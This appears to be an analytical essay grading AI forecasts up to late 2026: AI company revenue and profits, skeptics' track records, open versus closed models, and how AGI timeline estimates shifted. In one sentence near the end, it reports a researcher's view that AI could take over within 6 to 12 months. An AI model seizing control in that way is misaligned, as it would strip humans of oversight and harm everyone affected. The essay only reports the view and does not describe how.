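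Revenue is one of the few areas where events moved faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario's figure for 2026 is $55 billion. Anthropic's revenue had passed that by the end of July and was almost 50% above it by the end of October. OpenAI's revenue, which is counted more strictly, was within about 10% of the prediction in September.

Faster revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean that AI's abilities are also ahead of schedule. You and Bye distinguish between growth from better models and growth from more people adopting existing ones. They expect revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. They also see a possible slowdown within 2026, because the two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

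Valuations rose more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that level until October. For 2026, the scenario puts the leading company at $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Its shares opened 34% higher on November 19, which briefly made it worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

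Measured in doublings from $300 billion, Anthropic's valuation made about three-quarters of the predicted rise at the IPO price and about nine-tenths at the opening price. The scenario was further off on the ratio of value to revenue. Its company is worth about 45 times its run rate, while Anthropic's IPO price valued it at less than 19 times its own. Investors may have paid less per dollar of revenue because they expected growth to slow or costs to stay high.

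### Revenue is not profit

Gary Marcus's doubts about the AI business concern profit more than revenue. An AI company with high revenue can still lose money if it spends more than that on computing power and staff. Until October 2026, outsiders had little evidence about AI companies' profits beyond leaks and company statements. Anthropic's IPO filing that month gave detailed figures for the first half of the year, when its revenue was $16.3 billion.

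| Measure | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $1.6 billion |
| Cash from operations | Inflow of $3.9 billion |

A forecast that Anthropic would lose money could be right or wrong depending on which measure of profit is used. The net loss is among the largest any company has recorded in half a year, but $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that can convert into shares, so it is a poor guide to whether selling AI is profitable. The adjusted profit overstates Anthropic's performance because it leaves out the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay. The operating loss is the fairest single measure, and it came to about 4% of revenue. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.2 billion.

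The prediction that AI developers would keep losing money therefore still held for Anthropic in mid-2026, but only barely. Its adjusted operating margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second.

Future costs are the strongest remaining argument for the skeptics. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Some contracts require payment even if the company doesn't use the capacity. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover the payments due in those twelve months but not later ones. Anthropic can afford its commitments only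 if its revenue keeps growing, and it told investors that it expected its losses to continue.

### Public concern

By contrast, the AI Digest respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

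A few respondents predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and fears about AI safety to capture the public's attention. Epoch AI suspects that most of the others chose a small round number. The shares are so small that a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% means two more people in a poll of 1,000, while the forecast implied sixteen more.

The question is also a poor measure of concern. Pollsters ask people for the most important problem, so someone who worries a lot about AI but more about prices isn't counted as concerned about AI. Cotra, who also overestimated the result, called the measure awkward. She said she would rather track where AI typically ranks among people's concerns, but she knew of no regular poll that asks this. In August 2026 *AI 2027* named public attention as its biggest forecasting error and said AI had become much more prominent over the previous year, although this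 poll hadn't shown it.

Cotra's forecast for December 2026 is again 2%, with a 20% chance of 7% or more. She also predicted that optimists about AI would outnumber pessimists by about 4 percentage points at the end of the year. She based this on a poll by David Shor, in which optimists led by 4.4 points and 24% were unsure. She allowed a 20% chance that pessimists would lead by 10 points or more. Her prediction applies only to a poll with similar methods, so surveys about whether people are worried about AI, or think it is developing too fast, can't test it.

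## Skeptics' predictions on reliability, scaling and competition

Marcus's doubts about profits are part of a longer set of predictions, which he publishes and grades about once a year. People who dispute his record mostly disagree about how much credit he deserves, because many of his predictions were uncontroversial.

### Marcus's list for 2024

In March 2024, Marcus posted seven predictions for the year. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI announced that December. A critic then checked the list at his request by writing out the opposite of each prediction and asking which version described 2024 better.

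| Prediction for 2024 | Critic's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| 7–10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. The critic thought 4 was also defensible, but that 5 would be a stretch.

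Marcus's first prediction was that there would be 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level. Using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the critic counted more than 20, from over ten companies. The critic therefore judged the prediction wrong, but gave Marcus some credit for expecting such models to become common. Marcus replied that only about two had existed when he made the prediction.

The opposite of the second prediction is that 2024 brought a massive advance. The critic thought it clearly had, because OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step, and gave Marcus no points. Marcus objected that he had named a specific yardstick, GPT-5, when nearly everyone thought it was imminent. Market prices partly support him. In January 2024, traders gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of coming out before 2025, and it didn't. Marcus was right about the release, but he had also predicted no massive advance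 of any kind, so half a point seems fairer than zero.

The results of this test also depend on how the grader words the opposite of a prediction. For corporate adoption, the critic's opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest in US history, which leaves out everything between modest and record-breaking. Marcus also noted that many companies had tried AI without getting the return they expected, which isn't lasting adoption.

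### Sixteen out of 17 for 2025

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the high-confidence predictions as correct, though most of the 17 were easy.

About ten of Marcus's predictions were ones that hardly any serious forecaster disputed, including that there would be no AGI in 2025, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to it, and that copyright lawsuits would continue. Aschenbrenner didn't expect AGI before 2027, and the median respondent to the AI Digest survey put human-level AI in 2030. On AGI, Marcus was mainly disagreeing with Elon Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025.

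Another four predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. Marcus wrote that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would each "continue to haunt" generative AI, which would be true at almost any error rate above zero. He also predicted that agents would be far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". *AI 2027* had made a similar prediction about agents for everyday computer use.

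The predictions that did divide forecasters were mostly ones he was less confident in. With medium confidence, he wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year in which valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose sharply. With low confidence, he suggested that no model would be a huge leap beyond GPT-4 in every field. He was right to be less sure of these, but as a result the score of 16 out of 17 is weak evidence of whether he or the compute counters understood AI better.

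He did well compared with the boldest optimists. Taylor found in *2025 in AI predictions* that most predictions about 2025 in a convenience sample had overestimated AI, but noted that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the near future. One optimist gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but an OpenAI model solved one about eight months after the deadline. On a yearly scorecard, this near miss counts the same as a prediction that is off by decades.

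For 2026, Marcus predicted no AGI, household robots that were "all demo and very little product", more work on alternatives to language models, and a growing backlash that would make AI an issue in the US midterm elections. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year the AI bubble peaked. He expected these predictions to be less accurate than his previous ones, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

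The peak came later than that. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at three times OpenAI's October 2025 value. Six days earlier, Marcus (2026) had admitted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. He thought the bubble was finally popping because, over six months, shares had fallen 29% at Nvidia, 35% at Oracle and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. He has been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, so even if he is right this time, an investor who acted on his first warning would have missed more than three years of gains.

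### Scaling and longer reasoning

Marcus's most important disagreement with the compute counters is about scaling. Since 2022 he has argued that training ever-larger language models would eventually stop producing worthwhile gains. He considers scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more compute and data, to be only patterns that hold for a while.

Aschenbrenner took some of this seriously. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he warned that developers were running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public collection of web pages held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text again helps at first, but the gain falls to almost nothing after about 16 repetitions. He wrote that without a new method, progress would level off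 despite all the investment.

He expected that letting models think for longer when they answer a question would be one way out. He estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for a few minutes, or hundreds of tokens, while months of work would take millions of tokens, about 4 OOMs more computing power per answer. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra computing power during play had replaced about 1 OOM in training. At that rate, 4 OOMs of longer thinking would be worth about 3.3 OOMs of training, which he rounded to 3, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought a small amount of extra training, in which models learned to plan and to correct their own errors, might be enough to make this longer thinking possible.

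OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, three months after Aschenbrenner published the essay. Applying the Hex exchange rate to language models was a guess, and nobody has confirmed that it holds. But he correctly predicted where the next large gains would come from and roughly how developers would get them.

Marcus was partly right too. GPT-4.5 disappointed, and the largest known training run grew little between early 2025 and mid-2026. He has used "diminishing returns" and "hitting a wall" loosely enough for readers to take either phrase in two ways. If he meant that bigger training runs alone were bringing smaller gains, the evidence up to mid-2026 supports him. But the evidence is strongly against the broader claim that AI progress as a whole would slow down, because reasoning models went on to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

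His most precise forecast on this subject, made with low confidence, was that 2025 might bring more models like o1, which would be good at tasks where developers could generate high-quality training data but only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere. *A Bear Case*, an essay by another skeptic, similarly predicted that reasoning training would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification", meaning fields where a computer can check the answer.

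This idea has held up better than the general claim about a wall. The most impressive results have been in mathematics, where software can check a proof, while OpenAI's researchers still found agents weak at judging which experiments were worth running. But *A Bear Case* also predicted that models up to GPT-6 would bring only "subtle quality-of-life improvements and meaningless benchmark jumps". Customers were by then paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of more than $130 billion a year, which strongly suggests that they found the models useful. Much of that money goes to coding agents, so progress may still have been much slower in fields where answers are hard to check.

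### Hallucination

Marcus predicted that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucination in 2024, and that the problem would persist in 2025. Even the critic who gave him 3.25 out of 7 agreed that the 2024 prediction was unambiguously correct.

The prediction was still correct in late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact, as a share of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rates for four leading models differed widely in October and November 2026.

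| Model | Developer | Share of guesses among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These rates are the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, at a rate of 59% it would give about 24 false answers and admit ignorance on the other 16. At 4%, it would give one or two false answers.

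The high rates support Marcus's forecast, since one of the strongest models available still guessed more often than it admitted ignorance. The low rates are a problem for his explanation that invented facts are a fault of language models in general, because Gemini 4 Argon is also a language model and rarely guessed on this test. Developers can apparently reduce guessing a great deal if they make it a priority. However, a test of short factual questions doesn't show how often a model invents something in a long report or legal brief, where Marcus's examples usually come from.

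### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has made one prediction with exact terms. On December 30, 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

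| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language |
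| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Brundage therefore needs a 91% chance of winning (10/11) to break even. Anyone who gave AI less than a 91% chance would want Marcus's side, so readers can infer almost nothing from the odds about how confident Marcus is. Both men have also promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

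In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, a fair bet would have had Marcus risking nearly five times as much as Brundage, but he risked only a tenth as much.

A panel of judges will decide, and some of the rules favor Brundage. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. The proof task became narrower after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. AI must now convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the proofs may rely only on results that are in formal libraries or close to them.

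Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Even if it does seven of them, it must also write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay or make a Nobel-caliber discovery, with little or no human help. Few people could do any of those three, so Marcus could win even if AI does most office work better than most office workers.

Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this correct and thought AI could perhaps do the reading task by then. The prediction doesn't conflict with Brundage's side of the bet, which requires eight tasks only by the end of 2027.

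On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. That is his own count, not the judges', and it looks too low. Six days later, OpenAI published its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which one of its models had translated into Lean. The proof task looks well within reach by the deadline, although it involves converting 20 papers by other people rather than a proof that AI has just written. Some of the reading and writing tasks may also be within reach, depending on how strictly the judges treat occasional mistakes. The bug-free code and the prizewinning work are much more doubtful, and Marcus was still the favorite at the end of 2026.

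### Brooks and Zitron

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent decades at MIT and founded several robot companies, has kept a more careful record than Marcus. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. In most, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year, and in some he also gave a year by which it would. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) graded several early because he thought the outcome was no longer in doubt.

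| Prediction from 2018 | Not before | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo plans to reach ten cities in 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| Robots that bring packages from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
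| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a lab, 2030 as a product | No lab demonstration |

Brooks has been right about robots, and people thought his predictions very pessimistic when he made them. But "not before 2028" is a safe forecast because it counts as correct whether the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks says that several of these dates were too optimistic, and that robots able to care for the elderly are "much, much further away" than 2028.

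He is less convincing about language models. In 2018 he predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts language models as that next big thing, while admitting that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what it would be. But his own description of how language models work makes clear that they are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader would say they don't meet the "beyond deep learning" condition.

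He also gives himself credit when a technology arrives earlier than he predicted but companies quietly rely on human help, as when Waymo's remote staff advise its cars. This is a reasonable point about the cars' independence, but it makes his predictions harder to disprove. For the 50 cities, however, he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers, which made his prediction easier to disprove.

The writer Ed Zitron has a much worse record. In November 2024 he called Meta a dying company and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Luu shows in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that all three companies' revenue grew by 15% to 22% in 2025 and even faster in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini had reached 750 million users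 by the deadline. In January 2026 he wrote that models were basically the same as a year earlier, but the best score on the FrontierMath test had risen considerably in that time.

Luu started from a list of predictions that ChatGPT had compiled, so the sample may not be representative. But Luu read the original posts and left out claims that couldn't be false, such as Zitron's statement that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. The contrast with Brooks suggests that skeptics did best when they predicted slow progress with physical machines, and worst when they predicted that software would stop improving.

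### Open models and lasting advantages

Aschenbrenner and Marcus made nearly opposite predictions about competition. Aschenbrenner expected leading companies to keep their best algorithms secret and pull away from one another and from open models, which anyone can download and run. He wrote that open source would have "a much harder time competing". Marcus expected companies to converge on similar models because they all used similar methods and data. As a result, he expected that no company would keep much of a technical lead and that prices would fall.

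A reviewer who graded *Situational Awareness* two years after its publication called the prediction about open models the essay's only clear error. By mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the leading closed ones and cost far less to use. The reviewer thought this also weakened the essay's case for guarding AI secrets as a matter of national security, because secrecy delays a rival only briefly if it can download a model nearly as good a few months later.

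Another reader objected that open models were still far behind, and that investors would not put so much money into closed models if they had no lasting advantage. The reviewer accepted that "fading" and "having no moat" are different claims, and that the second was still unsettled. The reviewer also said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months, lasting for two generations of models, would change the grade. Some of the open models' progress may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, open developers partly depend on the closed companies they are trying to catch, but it would also show that advances are hard to keep exclusive.

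How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind on its combined index of abilities in the first months of 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the two most recent measurements, and both are larger. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September, and six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October.

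Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, since any developer can train a model on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Open models may therefore have fallen somewhat further behind since then, as Aschenbrenner expected, but by months rather than years. A six-month lag is also a larger difference in ability when the best models are improving faster.

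Open models have also become more useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but by August 2026 the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that companies would stop publishing their best methods, but he overestimated how much this would hold back everyone else.

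Marcus's prediction was closer. OpenAI lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project estimated the top company's technical lead at no more than two months in early 2026. But Marcus also expected 7 to 10 companies to share modest profits, and most of the revenue from AI models has gone to a few American companies that were already among the leaders in 2024. Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in October 2026, when open models were about half a year behind, so its customers evidently placed a high value on a lead of a few months.

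## Forecast dates for general AI and how they moved

Most of these disputes are ultimately about when AI will be able to do most or all of the work that people do. Nobody can score forecasts of that date yet, but several of the forecasters have revised theirs, and a large revision shows that something surprised them.

### The survey of researchers

The 2022 round of ESPAI ran from June to August, a few months before ChatGPT came out (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). Respondents put even odds on HLMI by 2060, only one year earlier than the date given six years before, 2061. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, the date was 2047.

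The 2022 forecast implied that HLMI was 37 years away as of 2023. Fourteen months after that forecast, respondents put it 24 years away, about a third less. Either the 2022 forecast was badly off, or the survey produces a very noisy number. The revision can't be part of a steady trend, because two more of the same size would move the forecast to 2034 and then to 2021, which is already past.

Researchers' opinions did change between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers. Asking about fixed years produces later dates, but even the 2023 respondents asked that way put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

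The 13-year revision also shows signs of noise. The survey asked about the same 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, and their expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later. The year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027. If respondents had concluded that AI was advancing much faster, these nearer dates should have moved more. The question's wording also affected the answers more than the year of news did, since the answers to the two wordings (17 and 34 years) differ by more than 13 years.

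The gap between forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" is even larger. ESPAI asked some respondents when HLMI would arrive and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The second group's even-odds year was 2116, about 70 years later than the first group's, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder.

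The 2116 date also depends on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that the researchers have to choose a curve to fit to each person's answers and a way to combine the curves. Half the respondents usually gave probabilities for no more than 50 years ahead, so for them a date 93 years away comes from the shape of the curve. The 2022 survey's equivalent date was 2164, and neither date deserves much weight.

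AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up the result in its title as "sooner than we thought". But at least one date moved later. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 2054, four years later than the 2023 respondents did. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

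### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and one about "general" AI. For each, a single system must pass a list of tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes both lists. The weak version must:

- pass for human in a conversation with judges;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests everyday knowledge;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
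- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play.

The general version must get through a two-hour conversation that includes images and audio, do well on MMLU and a set of programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions, which requires a robot.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
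| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| By early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The crowd's 2023 forecast, reported by The Decoder at the time, put weakly general AI in January 2026, which proved too early. Its forecast from before ChatGPT was closer to its view in late 2026, which suggests that forecasters overreacted to the new chatbots. But the tests that define weakly general AI are an odd measure of ability. By autumn 2026 AI had settled a Millennium Prize problem, yet the question was still open because no single system had passed all four tests, which include a 1980s Atari game. The forecasts may partly reflect guesses about when someone will run the tests.

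The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 by early 2025. By about June 2026, it had moved almost three years later, to February 2033, and it then moved 27 months earlier within a few months. That reversal suggests forecasters had put too much weight on the disappointments of 2025. Even after the reversal, they saw a one-in-four chance that general AI would arrive after October 2036.

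The site's forecasts aren't consistent with each other, either. On another question, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from separate questions don't have to agree, and only 357 people answered the one about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, a reader's impression of the crowd's view could vary considerably depending on the question they looked at.

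### How LEAP's panel changed its mind

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panelists rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
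| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, which fits their record of underestimating AI on exams. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level (the difference between credit cards and electricity) in nine months, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the averages don't show how much individual participants changed their minds.

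The spring 2026 wave also included a question about AGI. To qualify, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost up to five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

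The 2050 date assumes that agreement comes this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. For an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. Experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different answers, but it is seven years later than 2050 with no change in the experts' forecasts.

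### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first wave described three versions of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Critics objected that this was already a lot of progress and that panelists couldn't choose anything slower, which might have raised their expectations. A researcher on the study replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow option also covered slower outcomes. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

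Later events partly supported each side. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, a description that was out of date in mathematics by September 2026. But in mid-2026 Brooks still knew of no laboratory robot that could get around almost any US home.

The more damaging objection was that the institute had reported predicted shares of the panel's votes as if they were probabilities. Someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap to superhuman AI, and otherwise expects almost no progress, could predict either that "rapid" will get 100% of the votes, which is the most likely share, or 51%, which is the average share.

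The wording the institute adopted in December 2025 is accurate, but it gives the panel no probability for any of the three scenarios.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for the arrival of AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title as their best guess.

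A forecast's most likely year can differ from its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 48% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. The forecaster also sees a 72% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, so that outcome wouldn't show that the forecast was bad.

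The AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast dates for general AI during 2025. It published a new model on December 31, and four weeks later it published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. Since then it has moved the dates earlier three times.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
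| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |

A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is harder, so the change in dates understates how far the forecasts moved between April and November.

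The April revision came partly from new data and partly from a changed assumption. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

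A simple calculation shows how much each change matters. It starts from the 1.5-hour horizon of April 2026 and uses 2,000 hours as a year's work.

| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work, doubling every 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 months |
| Three years of work, doubling every 4 months | 12.0 | 48 months |
| One year of work, doubling every 4 months | 10.4 | 42 months |

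The shorter doubling time, which is based on measurements, accounts for about three-quarters of the change. The group's own model gives earlier dates because it allows the doublings to speed up.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave the most weight to the trend in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. If uplift was 1.04, the low end of METR's figures, the same calculation gives spring 2030. The group hardly changed its dates that month.

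METR's report on Anthropic in November had a much larger effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

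That is a lot to conclude from one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. AI's share would then make progress about 1.24 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.3). Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the 2027 date doesn't depend on one model, but several of those methods rely on the same data from Anthropic.

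Others also revised their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had lost credibility relative to Yudkowsky over the olympiad, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many skeptics did not change their views, and people who change their minds dramatically get more attention.

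### Different events under similar names

| Source | What has to happen | Includes physical work? | Latest even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2047 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Yes | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
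| Metaculus, 2026 | One system passes the weaker set of tests | No | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | One system passes the harder set of tests | Yes, one assembly task | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace human AI researchers | No | 2027 |

Some of these dates differ because the forecasts cover different abilities and assume different conditions. AI could replace AI researchers years before it could wire a house. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the Metaculus questions have no such condition.

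Definitions don't fully explain the gap between the two surveys. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, so it should be much easier to reach than HLMI. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years after ESPAI's, when AI was far better, yet they gave a date three years later. This may be partly because they were predicting when a majority of colleagues would agree that the milestone had been reached, which could take time, and partly because the panel includes economists and policy experts as well as computer scientists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field. A chart that joined the two dates would show expert forecasts moving later between 2023 and 2026, but LEAP's own repeated question shows them moving earlier.

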